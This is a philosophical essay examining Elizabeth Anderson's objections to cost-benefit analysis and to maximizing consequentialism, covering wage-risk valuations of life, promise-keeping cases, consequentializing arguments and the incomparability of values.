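A reader supplied Brewer's description in a discussion of *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Gelman doubts that dangerous jobs generally pay more, and he relies on the economist Peter Dorman. In *Risk without reward* (2023), Dorman and Les Boden dispute the claim that higher wages fully compensate workers for the risks they face. Other readers cited newer and better-designed studies that do find a premium. Dorman replied that he wouldn't be surprised by a premium in Alaskan fishing, where the dangers are vivid and capable workers are hard to find. It seems reasonable to conclude that some workers get a premium for risk, and that they are more likely to get it if they know the risk and can afford to turn the job down. Anderson's objection holds either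 way, because the calculation has no basis without a premium, and any premium still reflects how badly the worker needed the money.

Poverty distorts the figure. If one worker will accept a risk of one in 100,000 for $30 and a richer one requires $120, the same formula values their lives at $3 million and $12 million. The poorer worker may care just as much about dying but have more urgent uses for the money.

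A price that is fair for a risk people choose may be wrong for a risk others impose on them. At an event recorded in the Center for American Progress' *Putting a Price on Human Life* (2004), a speaker described research, partly funded by wireless companies, that opposed restrictions on phone calls while driving. The economists compared what drivers would pay for their calls with a "price" of deadly risks, based mainly on wages for dangerous jobs. Unlike those workers, a pedestrian run over by a distracted driver never accepted a wage for the danger.

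The other part of Anderson's case concerns the difference between consumers and citizens, which the philosopher Mark Sagoff had also stressed. Sagoff asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many would have enjoyed the resort. Yet almost all thought the government should not allow it, so their spending as consumers would have supported a project that they would have voted to stop as citizens.

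Posner and Sunstein (2020) think cost–benefit analysis can take account of convictions like these, because people lose welfare when others violate values they care about, and officials can measure the loss by asking people what they would pay to prevent it. But they concede that preventing such losses is not the main reason to protect moral values, which grants much of Anderson's case. Sagoff's students thought it would be wrong to build the resort, which is a claim others could dispute, rather than a prediction that the resort would upset them. If they were mistaken, their distress is a poor reason to block it, and if they were right, it hardly matters how much they could afford to pay.

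An economist might answer that the students gave up nothing by saying no, while a consumer has to give up something. People do express noble opinions more freely when somebody else will pay, so there is good reason not to take every show of hands at face value. But that doesn't make spending a more honest answer to the same question, because someone deciding where to ski is not considering whether the valley should stay wild.

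### Corrected preferences

Defenders of preference satisfaction can appeal to better preferences than the ones people actually have. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that only a person's *true* preferences count, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind for making a choice. Dana's preference for cigarettes would presumably disappear. The men at New Idria might have demanded much more money if they had fully understood what the vapor would do to them. Harsanyi's proposal answers much of the complaint about whims and addictions while keeping the person's own point of view as the standard.

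The difficulty is to know which preferences need correcting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a common model of human choice, in which the probability that someone chooses option *c* is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of *c*).

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If we reverse the sign of β and of every utility, the two changes cancel out and the model predicts exactly the same behavior. Dana's choices are therefore equally consistent with her usually choosing what she most wants and with her wanting the opposite of everything she seems to want and usually failing to get it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that favoring simpler explanations doesn't reliably rule out absurd hypotheses like the second. We reject such hypotheses because we already know a good deal about what people have reason to want, so we have to rely on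 that knowledge before we can correct the preferences.

Facts and careful reasoning may also fail to correct preferences that people have formed under hardship. Sen cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta in which nearly half of the widowers but only about one widow in forty described their health as poor or indifferent. The widows had good reason to expect little, and people with low expectations may not ask for much. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Amartya Sen as Paternalist* objects to this distrust of people's choices, as its title suggests. The charge is fair if officials decide on their own what the widows would want in better circumstances, but less so if the widows take part in the discussion, hear how other women live, and then say what they think. Such a discussion is close to the exchange of reasons that Anderson recommends, although a government often has to act before one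 can take place.

Even if the correction succeeds, the result is still a ranking. A perfectly informed Dana might put the nurses above the mug, but that ranking would not show what she would regard as letting them down. Harsanyi's view is still an improvement, and the more carefully someone corrects preferences by examining the reasons for them, the less Anderson has to object to.

### The cost of refusing to measure

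Cost–benefit analysis need not assume that willingness to pay is what people ultimately value. The economist Tyler Cowen contrasts an extreme reading, on which governments should adopt any policy that passes the test, with a modest one, on which the test is only one factor in the decision. Anderson's objections seriously weaken the extreme reading but weaken the modest one much less, because an official can learn something from the $61 premium if she remembers how the workers came to accept it.

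She also can't avoid trade-offs by declaring some goods special. In the Cato Institute's *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, James DeLong makes this point against Steven Kelman, who had opposed putting dollar values on things nobody buys or sells. A town that treasures its river must still decide whether to spend its next million dollars on the river or a clinic. Defenders of cost–benefit analysis fear that without it, regulators would fall back on interest-group power or on the "dogmas, intuitions, pure expressivism" that *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* lists among the alternatives.

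Recent events have strengthened their case. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that in January 2026 the EPA ended its longstanding practice of pricing health benefits when it sets pollution limits. According to a New York Times article that Gelman quotes, the agency now calculates only companies' compliance costs for fine particles and ozone. The EPA didn't have to argue that lives are beyond price to leave them out of the calculation, and leaving them out effectively sets their value at zero.

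Critics have used the same kind of arithmetic against the agency. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes an analysis that corrected the EPA's assumptions and accounting errors and found that scrapping the standards would produce a net loss of $670 billion instead of the projected net benefit. In *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette had already reminded environmentalists that economic methods can help their cause, for instance by showing that nuclear power is not cost-effective. Anderson could fairly answer that the EPA counted only one side of the accounts, which she never recommended. But goods without a price are easy to overlook when everything weighed against them has a price.

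An agency can make some decisions without putting a dollar value on life. If it has $100 million and must choose between a rule that saves fifty lives and one that saves five, it can pick the first. The decision is harder when there is also money for the second rule, which the agency could either spend or leave with taxpayers. If it adopts only the first rule, it has spent $2 million per life and refused to spend $20 million, even if nobody calculated those figures. Anderson can say that the figures are by-products of a decision that officials should make on other grounds, such as whether the people at risk had agreed to it. Those grounds might well justify spending more per life on a poisoned water supply than on mountaineering. But if one agency stops at $2 million per life and another at $20 million, and nobody can give a reason for the difference, then moving money from the second to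 the first would save more people at no extra cost, and officials who refuse to calculate the figures are unlikely to notice this.

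## Why Anderson rejects maximizing good outcomes, and the consequentialist replies

An official who moves money to the rule that saves more lives per dollar is trying to do as much good as possible. Consequentialists judge every act in this way. Since an act can turn out in more than one way, they usually weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and they say that one should choose the act *a* for which this sum is highest:

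EV(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × v(*o*)

Here p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if one does *a*, and v(*o*) is how good that outcome would be. An act with a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of one worth nothing scores 9. Engineers who train AI systems to maximize expected reward use a rule of the same form. Under such a rule, friends, promises and paintings can affect what one should do only by affecting v.

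Under Anderson's expressive theory, people decide what to do without calculating a sum. They ask whether they could act in this way, for this reason, and still have the attitudes that the people involved merit. The answer often depends on history. In a passage Piper quotes, Anderson says that what it makes sense to do now depends essentially on what one has done in the past. A woman who promised to feed her neighbor's cat has a reason to feed it that she would otherwise lack, however hungry the cat is.

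### From people to states of affairs

Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, quotes the core of Anderson's argument that states of affairs get their value from the people and things in them. Together with her theory of action, it yields an argument against maximizing:

1. A thing is intrinsically valuable if it makes sense to value it directly, whether or not it makes sense to value anything else.
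2. Our basic ways of valuing, such as love, respect and consideration, are attitudes to people, animals and things, not to facts about them.
3. So most states of affairs are only extrinsically valuable. It makes sense to care about them only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals and things they involve.
4. An action is rational when it adequately expresses the attitudes that those people, animals and things merit.
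5. Some of these attitudes forbid us to treat a person in certain ways, even when doing so would produce a state of affairs that we have good reason to prefer.
6. So it is not always rational to produce the best state of affairs.

The second premise is plausible for love. A father may want a state of affairs, such as his daughter's cough clearing up, but he loves the daughter herself. Other attitudes are directed at states of affairs, as when people hope that it will stop raining or are glad that a war is over. Anderson has to say that these attitudes are not basic. She is probably right about most of them, because a person who cared about nobody would have little reason to be glad that a war was over. The word "most" in the third premise allows for exceptions.

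The first three premises don't count against maximizing by themselves. A doctor may want her patients to be well only because she cares about the patients, and still try to cure as many as she can. In the same way, someone could agree that only people, animals and things are valuable in themselves, and add that the proper way to value them is to make things go as well for them as possible. Michael Zimmerman, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, likewise points out that accounts of value in terms of fitting attitudes are compatible with consequentialism, so long as being fitting and being right are different things. One can therefore accept the whole of Anderson's rational attitude theory and remain a consequentialist. Her case against maximizing depends on the fourth and fifth premises, which concern action. (She also argues that it makes no sense to maximize goods that share no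 common scale, but that is a separate argument.)

For Anderson, consequences matter because caring about someone includes wanting good things for her. A father gives his daughter medicine because it will stop her cough, and if it didn't work he would have no reason to give it. But his respect for other people rules out some ways of stopping the cough, such as taking the medicine from another sick child.

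### Three promises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a man called Abe, who could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Suppose each has promised to sit with a friend before an operation, in three different hospitals. Abe's friend is Dora. That morning he hears that Bert and Carl, whom he hardly knows, are going sailing instead. If he drives to the marina, he has a 90 percent chance of persuading both to keep their promises and a 10 percent chance of persuading neither, but he will miss his hour with Dora. Any patient whose friend doesn't come will spend that hour frightened and alone.

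Let each broken promise count as −10, which covers the lonely hour and anything bad about the breach itself. If Abe goes to the hospital, Bert and Carl will both break their promises, for a total of −20. If he goes to the marina, there will be one certain breach and a 10 percent chance of two more:

−10 + 0.1 × (−20) = −12

The maximizing rule therefore requires him to go to the marina, as it would whenever his chance of success was above one half. Counting a broken promise as bad in itself doesn't change this, because two broken promises are then worse than one in that respect too.

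Most people would say that Abe should go to the hospital, and Anderson's theory explains why. If he goes to the marina, his reason for leaving Dora alone is that two other patients will have company. He is treating her as one of three people who need a visitor, when she is a friend relying on him. The two strangers merit his consideration, and he can show it by phoning Bert from the hospital corridor, but he has promised them nothing. Abe may well agree that it would be better, all told, for one patient to be alone than for two, but on this view he may not abandon Dora to bring that about.

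Other consequences could change the answer. If Bert was due to donate blood that a patient urgently needed, staying with Dora would show too little regard for that patient's life, and Dora would presumably tell Abe to go. Anderson doesn't say how much has to be at stake before Abe should leave, so a consequentialist can fairly complain that her theory is hard to apply. Consequentialism has a similar problem, because nobody knows how to measure the −10.

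### Jane's happiness

Bradley objects to Anderson's third premise. Suppose that Jane is intrinsically valuable. The state of affairs in which she is extremely happy for ten years is surely worth more than the one in which she is mildly happy for ten seconds. But if both get their value from Jane, it is hard to see why one is worth more, since she is equally a part of both. She is also equally a part of the state in which she is extremely *unhappy* for ten years, so that state ought to be valuable too.

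Anderson can answer that a state of affairs is worth wanting if people who care about Jane have reason to want it for her, not merely because she exists in it. They have more reason to want ten happy years for her than ten happy seconds, and good reason to dread ten miserable years. This answer meets the objection, but it means that to work out the value of a state, we have to know what is good for Jane as well as how valuable she is.

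Bradley argues that philosophers have been using "intrinsic value" for two different concepts. Followers of G. E. Moore want to know what makes a life, an outcome or a whole world better, so they need a kind of value that belongs to states of affairs, comes in degrees and can be negative. Followers of Kant, among whom Bradley includes Anderson, want to know how we ought to treat people and things. Their kind of value gives Jane a claim to respect, and it makes no sense to say that she has a negative amount of it. Bradley compares the dispute over whether intrinsic value comes in degrees to an argument with someone who insists that everything with mass has the same mass, where we would suspect that the person was not talking about mass.

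The two concepts help with a puzzle from Noah Lemos, one of Moore's followers. Lemos imagines a world full of permanently unconscious people. Such a world doesn't seem good, so he concludes that people are not intrinsically good. A Kantian can agree with him about the world and still hold that we may not treat the unconscious people however we like. Similarly, Anderson argued in a 1997 essay that respect for humanity doesn't require us to create more people or to minimize deaths. She inferred that intrinsic value cannot be added up. Bradley accepts this about her kind of intrinsic value but denies that it has any bearing on Moore's.

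He also suggests that Anderson needs both concepts. She complains that Moore overlooked meaningful work, athletic achievement, justice and freedom. If these goods are intrinsically valuable, not everything with intrinsic value is a person, an animal or a thing.

Bradley's argument succeeds against one way of rejecting consequentialism. We respect people and not states of affairs, but that doesn't show that states of affairs can't be better or worse in Moore's sense. Bradley leaves open whether a theory of right action should use Moore's concept, Kant's, both or neither. Abe, who already believes it is better for one patient to be lonely than for two, faces that question.

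Tucker's *From an Axiological Standpoint* challenges Anderson more directly. It argues that people cannot be ends because an end is a goal. My goal may be to listen to Lucy or to learn from her, but it can't be Lucy. That is true of goals, but Anderson calls Lucy an end in the sense that I might listen for Lucy's *sake*. Tucker concedes that if particular people and things have ultimate value, they may call for love and respect instead of promotion. He still thinks the value of states of affairs is more important for philosophers who study what is good, because they have traditionally studied lives, outcomes and worlds. Philosophers who study what we owe to people might have different priorities.

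### Honoring and promoting

In *Consequentialism*, Pettit (1991) asks how people should respond to the values they hold. To *promote* a value is to do what will lead to the most of it, no matter who ends up acting on it. To *honor* a value is to act on it oneself, even if this leaves less of it in the world. Abe honors loyalty by going to the hospital and promotes it by going to the marina. Consequentialists believe that we should honor values only when doing so promotes them, while their opponents believe that we should honor some values whether or not doing so promotes them.

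Pettit defends promotion on grounds of simplicity. His opponents agree that some values should be promoted. They don't think, for example, that the right response to the value of nuclear safety is to keep one's own reactor safe and let two others melt down. So Pettit needs only one kind of response to value, while his opponents need two, and an account of which response suits which value.

A simpler theory is preferable if it explains as much, but Anderson thinks consequentialism doesn't. She holds that there are many more than two proper responses, and that we could not make sense of our lives with just one. Her theory also differs from the one Pettit describes, in which people honor values such as loyalty. If Abe sat by Dora's bed in order to be a loyal person, he would be thinking about being loyal when he should be thinking about Dora.

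The difference matters because the idea of honoring a value raises the question of why, if broken promises are so bad, Abe should allow two in order to avoid one. This is puzzling if he keeps his promise because broken promises are bad. On Anderson's view, he keeps it because Dora is his friend and he gave her his word, and neither fact is a reason to make strangers keep promises to each other.

Pettit also requires impartiality. Philosophical Disquisitions (2013), a blog that examines his arguments, explains that a consequentialist in Pettit's sense must pick the option that is best from a universal point of view, without giving his own point of view any special status. This requirement suits institutions well. In *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, Pettit reminds readers that he finds it hard to avoid consequentialism about the institutions that political philosophers discuss. A hospital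 deciding on its visiting hours should try to spare as many patients as possible a lonely wait, and it has no friendships that could call for partiality. Even here Anderson would add a restriction, because she thinks that institutions can express contempt. It would take a further argument to show that Abe should decide as a hospital does.

### Loving without calculating

A consequentialist could agree that Abe should not be thinking about totals. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton 1984) begins with John, who has always seemed a model husband. When a friend admires the care he takes of his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne would have some cause to be hurt if she heard him explain his devotion as a sensible division of labor.

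Railton contrasts John with Juan, who lives in a different city from his wife, Linda. When she is feeling low, he goes to see her without first working out whether the fare would do more good as a donation to charity. But he would try to live differently if he came to believe he couldn't defend his way of life morally. Railton calls Juan a *sophisticated consequentialist*. *The Alienation Objection* describes such a person as committed to leading a life that meets the consequentialist standard, but not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist. The world probably goes better if people love each other as Juan loves Linda than if everyone reasons like John.

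So consequentialists need not be cold, and a sophisticated one in Abe's position might drive straight to the hospital without considering the marina. But Railton keeps the maximizing rule as the test of right action. He allows that a particular visit of Juan's might be wrong by that test, even if it is best for Juan to be the kind of man who makes such visits. If −12 and −20 are the right figures, he would have to say the same of Abe, whereas on Anderson's view Abe has done nothing wrong.

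Anderson won't separate how we think from what justifies our actions, and she says that a meaningful life requires us to use the expressive theory for both. Piper fairly asks why someone who believes in so many kinds of value should insist on a single standard of rationality. But Anderson's demand has some force in a case like Juan's. If what really justifies his visits to Linda is that such visits tend to be for the best, he may have good reason not to tell her so.

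Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton is wrong to locate the problem in people's motives. Whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on the conditions that govern it, which include more than the motives people act on. If a friend never thought about the general good when he was with you, but would drop you if he learned that the friendship was not for the best overall, you might reasonably feel that you had been on probation.

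Railton could reply that every friendship has conditions, since most of us would drop a friend who turned out to be a murderer. That seems right, so the problem can't be that Juan's love is conditional. But the murderer loses his friends because of what he did, whereas Linda could lose Juan only because people elsewhere needed him more.

Consequentialists can also answer the charge of coldness with what *The Alienation Objection* calls subsumption. A utilitarian's concern for the general good can simply be a concern for Dora, and for each of the other patients, for their own sakes. Tom Regan objected to treating individuals as "mere receptacles" for valuable experiences, but this utilitarian doesn't treat them that way. He accepts that states of affairs matter because people do, and he goes to the marina because he cares about two people he still has time to help. The reply deals well with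 the first three of Anderson's premises, but it doesn't give Dora any claim on Abe that the others lack.

### The cowboy and his herd

In his 2015 book, Pettit tries to give people like Dora such a claim. If Abe kept his word only when that was for the best, Dora would be at the mercy of his calculations. His loyalty instead gives her the security that Pettit prizes in love, virtue and respect. According to Hurley, Pettit denies that loyalty is valuable only because it leads to more visits, since he thinks that view would make a mockery of how we value our friends.

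Pettit even accounts for the reasons that interest Anderson. He distinguishes an *act*, which is what someone does, from an *action*, which includes the disposition behind it. Abe performs the same act whether he visits Dora out of friendship or because she might leave him her house, and it may be the right act either way. But the actions differ, and only the friendly one gives Dora the security of having a friend.

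Pettit explains how someone can have a disposition like this and also follow the maximizing rule by comparing him to a cowboy. The cowboy leaves the cattle alone while they are heading the right way, but he is still in control because he would ride over if one strayed. Similarly, a good consequentialist lets love and honesty guide him from day to day, and consults the rule only when something suggests they are about to lead him wrong. Pettit thinks every moral theory needs some such arrangement, because any plausible theory will require people to act out of love, virtue and respect.

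Hurley doubts that the arrangement works. Abe has just heard that Bert and Carl are going sailing, which is about as clear a sign as he could get that his loyalty will lead to a worse outcome. If he now consults the rule and drives to the marina, he never had the disposition that was supposed to protect Dora. If he goes to the hospital anyway, the rule is not controlling him, even from a distance. Hurley adds that other theories may not need a standby rule, because on some of them acting rightly just is acting virtuously, so there is no separate standard that virtue could violate.

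He also questions Pettit's reasons for putting promises on the same side as favoritism. Abe should keep his promises, whoever they are made to, and so should everyone else. This requirement is impartial, but it doesn't tell people to maximize promise-keeping. Pettit recognizes reasons to promote what is good for oneself and one's own, and reasons to promote what is good in general, but Abe's reason to keep his promise seems to be neither. Pettit (2023) still holds that consequentialism will stop conflicting with human psychology if it takes account of the values we ought to care about. Pettit may be right about the psychology, but explaining why it is good to have loyal friends is not enough to show that Abe acts rightly by being a loyal friend.

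### Building the promise into the outcome

The replies so far keep a common ranking of outcomes, but James Dreier and Douglas Portmore would change it. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes Dreier's method for turning a moral theory into a form of consequentialism. Whatever is relevant to whether an act is right, according to the theory, is built into the consequences. For example, if the theory is that we should not break promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

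We have seen that this is not enough for Abe, because two broken promises are worse than one. The next step is to let the ranking vary from person to person. A bystander may rank outcomes by the number of broken promises, while Abe gives extra weight to his own. If he multiplies his own breach by *k*, going to the marina scores

−10*k* + 0.1 × (−20) = −10*k* − 2,

which is worse than −20 whenever *k* is greater than 1.8. If he counts his own breach double, the maximizing rule sends him to the hospital.

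Larger numbers require larger weights. If fifty people were about to go sailing, and his chance of persuading them all was still 90 percent, *k* would have to be more than 45. For someone who thinks a promise binds whatever the numbers, no finite weight is large enough. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a corresponding treatment of an absolute ban on lying, in which each person assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. The formula then breaks down when there is any risk, because an act with a one-in-a-million chance of involving a lie has the same expected value as a certain lie, minus infinity. Dreier suggests giving the forbidden act *lexical* priority, which means comparing options on that point first and considering everything else only to break ties. But on a simple version of this rule, a tiny difference in the risk of lying would outweigh any number of deaths.

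If letting Dora down today would somehow prevent Abe from letting down two other friends next year, he would also need to give more weight to today's breach than to his later ones.

Suppose that Dreier can solve these problems. He concludes that consequentialism and its rivals differ only in notation, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. If so, Anderson and the consequentialists have been arguing about very little. But the same method also works in reverse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we could turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by stipulating that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure. We could also make it an expressive theory by stipulating that only such acts adequately express our regard for everyone. Anderson would hardly count this as a victory, because her disagreement with consequentialists is largely about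 why we should act in certain ways, and theories that recommend the same acts can still disagree about that.

### Portmore and the order of explanation

Portmore claims more than Dreier does. In Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, he argues that a moral theory should first rank the worlds a person could bring about, and then require the person to bring about the highest-ranked one, which is the one they ought to prefer. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he ought to prefer keeping them, even though a bystander need not share that preference. Portmore thinks this responsibility is a genuine reason for the preference, not a device for getting the right answer.

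Under his theory, Abe goes to the hospital, a result that Railton's and Pettit's theories have trouble reaching. But it gives up the idea that everyone should make the world as good as possible, which for many people was the attraction of consequentialism. According to a summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Garrett Cullity finds the notion of goodness relative to a person intelligible, because an attitude may be fitting for one person and not for another. He does not think that a consequentialism built on this notion is empty, but he finds it implausible on the whole.

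One objection, older than Portmore's theory, is that it gets the explanation backward. The Oxford philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross thought that if broken promises are bad, that is because breaking them is wrong. Christopher Howard sharpens the objection with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. You should refuse, and the reason surely has to do with the sixth person, who is not yours to use. On Portmore's theory, Howard argues, the reason is that you ought to prefer a world in which you yourself do not kill.

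The encyclopedia's reply is that both could be true. Because the sixth person merits respect, you ought to prefer not to use him, and because you ought to prefer this, it is wrong to kill him. Howard's objection overlooks this possibility. But anyone who gives this reply accepts much of Anderson's argument, since they agree that what a person merits comes before the ranking of outcomes and helps determine it.

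The remaining disagreement is about whether what Abe ought to prefer helps explain what he ought to do. Abe might reason: "Dora is my friend and I promised her. So I ought to prefer the outcome in which I go. So I ought to go." His reasoning would be just as good without the second sentence. Portmore can answer that every intentional action aims at some state of affairs. Even a man who runs for the sake of running aims at one, though only the state in which he is running. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that his reasons for running come from the value of that state.

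Anderson could also accept the consequentialist's ranking of outcomes without accepting consequentialism. Benjamin Sachs points out that once a consequentialist constructs a ranking that fits his opponent's verdicts, the opponent is free to adopt it. For Anderson, it would be a possibly useful record of what our attitudes to people require. Seth Lazar uses rankings of this kind to work out what a non-consequentialist theory implies when people don't know what will happen, without claiming that they explain why acts are right. Such a ranking could help Anderson, who says little about how sure Abe must be that someone's life is in danger before he should leave Dora's bedside.

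### The limits of redescription

Brown argues that some theories resist the recipe altogether. He makes the task as easy as he can for Dreier by ignoring questions about explanation. All he asks is whether there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes such that the right acts are those whose outcomes come at the top. He proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

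- **Agent neutrality:** which outcomes it is right to choose, from a given set, does not depend on who is choosing.
- **No dilemmas:** there is always at least one right option.
- **Dominance:** if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second is never right while the first is available.

Ordinary loyalty violates agent neutrality. If Abe and Bert could each choose between a world in which only Abe breaks a promise and one in which only Bert does, Abe should choose the second and Bert the first. Brown uses a formal result to answer the objection that they are still pursuing the same thing, as two runners in a race both aim to win. A ranking that covered both men would have to place Abe's outcomes relative to Bert's, but the theory's verdicts don't determine how. Many such rankings fit the verdicts equally well, so no single thing deserves to be called *the* good.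 Nathan Howard disagrees, arguing in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that a consequentialist who gives everyone the same aims can still forbid Abe to break his promise, provided that each person assesses outcomes in the first person, as ones in which "I" break a promise.

A theory with absolute prohibitions may violate the second condition. If Abe has promised two friends to be in two hospitals at the same hour, and breaking a promise is always wrong, he will act wrongly whatever he does. A complete ranking of a few options cannot have this result, because at least one option will rank at least as high as every other. Brown finds such dilemmas implausible, so he counts it in consequentialism's favor that it excludes them.

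His main example for the third condition is a theory that lets people settle for an outcome at least 80 percent as good as the best available. If the outcomes are worth 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so you may choose either of the first two. If an outcome worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold drops to 80. You may now choose the outcome worth 80, although the one worth 100 is still available and previously you could choose only that one of the two.

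Expressive norms can work like this too. In an example of Sen's, a polite guest will take an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing if there is only one. It is wrong for him to take a particular apple when the only alternative is to take nothing, but adding a second apple makes it right, even though he could still take nothing. Dreier could say that taking the *last* apple is a different outcome from taking one of two. That would build good manners into the outcomes, so we would need to know what good manners require before we could rank the outcomes.

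Brown ends by advising opponents of consequentialism, who often find themselves defending the odd-sounding claim that we should sometimes do less good than we could. He suggests that they instead deny that there is any such thing as the good, in the sense of one thing that everybody ought to maximize. Anderson could take this advice and still accept that it is worse for two patients to wait alone than for one. She would deny only that this comparison settles where Abe should spend the morning.

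## Choosing between goods that share no scale

Anderson also argues that maximizing makes no sense where goods share no scale, because there is no total to maximize. The strength of this argument depends on what people can still do without a scale. Two goods are *incommensurable* if no single unit measures the value of both. Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good.

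Goods can be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them, and still be comparable. The ancient Greeks discovered that no unit, however small, goes a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, yet the diagonal is plainly longer. Chang gives a similar example about value in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. We have no unit for measuring both justice and mercy, but a policy of proportional punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a parking attendant's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Incomparable goods, however, must be incommensurable, because if one unit measured both, we could use it to compare them.

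Tucker believes that neither idea can hold without the other. One argument he finds for this among pluralists is that comparing two kinds of goodness would require some further value to compare them in, and pluralists deny that there is one. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called the assumption behind such arguments "utterly baseless". People weigh a proposed building's appearance against its cost without having to think of beauty as a kind of saving.

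Chang insists that every comparison is made in some respect. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, and oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy. People who say we can't compare apples with oranges usually haven't said in what respect.

### The clarinetist's raise

The best-known argument for incomparability uses an example from Joseph Raz. Suppose Nina has two job offers, one as an orchestra clarinetist for $60,000 a year and one at a law firm for $90,000. She knows both kinds of life well. After weeks of thought, she concludes that neither would be the better career for her.

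The two offers are not equally good. If they were, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. The orchestra now raises its offer by $500. Nina thinks the new offer is better than the old one, but she still doesn't think it is better than the law firm's. So the original offers were not equally good, and since neither was better, they were incomparable. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. A version about preferences goes back at least to 1958, when R. Duncan Luce published it and credited Howard Raiffa.

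No single utility function can represent Nina's judgments. Call the careers C (clarinet), C⁺ (clarinet with the raise) and L (law). Since she ranks neither C nor L above the other, they must get the same number, say 70. C⁺ must get more than C, say 71. But then C⁺ also gets more than L, although she doesn't think it is better. If we lower C to 69, so that C⁺ and L both get 70, the numbers wrongly imply that law was better than the original orchestra job. Other numbers won't help, because

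u(C) = u(L) and u(C⁺) > u(C) together imply u(C⁺) > u(L).

Two utility functions can do what one cannot. Let the first give more importance to music and the second to money:

| | If music counts for more | If money counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 80 | 60 |
| **C⁺** | 81 | 61 |
| **L** | 60 | 80 |

If we count one career as better than another only when it scores higher in both columns, C⁺ is better than C, and neither is better or worse than L. (Vector-valued rewards in AI training rely on the same idea.) But Nina may not be able to tell from the table which job to take.

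Donald Regan denies that anything is incomparable. He holds that if we describe any two things fully enough, either one has more intrinsic value or the two are "precisely equal". On his view, Nina's first step is mistaken. Such different lives are very hard to compare, so she is not entitled to conclude that neither career is better and should say instead that she doesn't know.

Chang replies, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, that people sometimes have good evidence that neither option is better. In her example, a university committee has to choose the more talented of two philosophers, a metaphysician and an ethicist. The members read all of both candidates' work, consult experts across the country, argue at length and conclude that neither is more talented. This seems to be a judgment about the candidates rather than an admission that the committee can't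 tell who is more talented, and the members might well stand by it if one candidate turned out to be very slightly better than they had thought. Regan can say that the committee has missed something, but the more often careful people reach such conclusions, the less plausible it is that they are always mistaken.

Ignorance also doesn't fully explain Nina's attitude to the raise. Suppose she thinks each career is equally likely to be the better one, and by the same amount. Then the extra $500 should decide her choice, just as someone who has no idea which of two sealed boxes holds the better prize should take the one with a banknote taped to the lid. Regan would have to say either that Nina should accept the orchestra's offer, or that she is unsure even how likely each career is to be the better one.

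John Broome, another contributor to the collection, thinks that the word "better" is vague. If the law job paid $20,000 a year, the orchestra would be better for Nina, and if it paid $500,000, the law job would be. Between these is a range of salaries at which neither seems better. If the range contained only one salary, the two careers would be equally good at that salary, but Nina's reaction to the raise suggests that the range is wider. Broome argues that within it, the claim that law is better is neither true nor false, much like the claim that a man with thinning hair is bald.

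Broome's argument depends on the principle that if it is false that the orchestra is better, but not false that the law firm is better, then the law firm must be better. He thinks the law firm has an advantage in such a case, and that any advantage settles the comparison, as the slightest extra weight tips a scale. Chang answers that this holds for weight because we can measure weight in units, and that we have no reason to expect it to hold for goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions several counterexamples to the principle, but also reports a simpler argument for Broome's conclusion. We already know that words like "better" are vague, so if vagueness can explain Nina's judgments, we don't need to add incomparability.

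Chang thinks that Nina's careers may be comparable after all. She argues that besides being better, worse or equally good, two things can be *on a par*. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their creativity is too different for us to call it equal. But Mozart was certainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. Chang imagines a long row of painters, each slightly better than the last, from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. She thinks that such a small step could never turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

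Critics have questioned this argument, which resembles the notorious argument that nobody is bald because losing one hair never makes a man bald. But even if Chang is right, a utility function can't represent Nina's judgments, because it can't show that two careers are on a par. If Broome is right, no single utility function is correct. Only Regan's view allows for a correct ranking of the careers, and Nina doesn't know that ranking.

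### Ten billion works of art

In a 1997 essay quoted at length in Chang (2001), *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Anderson applies her theory of value to comparisons. If a thing is valuable only when it makes sense to value it, she argues, then one thing is more valuable than another only when judging it so has some practical use. So where nobody has a good reason to compare the overall value of two goods, it is neither true nor false that one is better. Anderson calls such goods "incommensurable", by which she means what Chang calls "incomparable".

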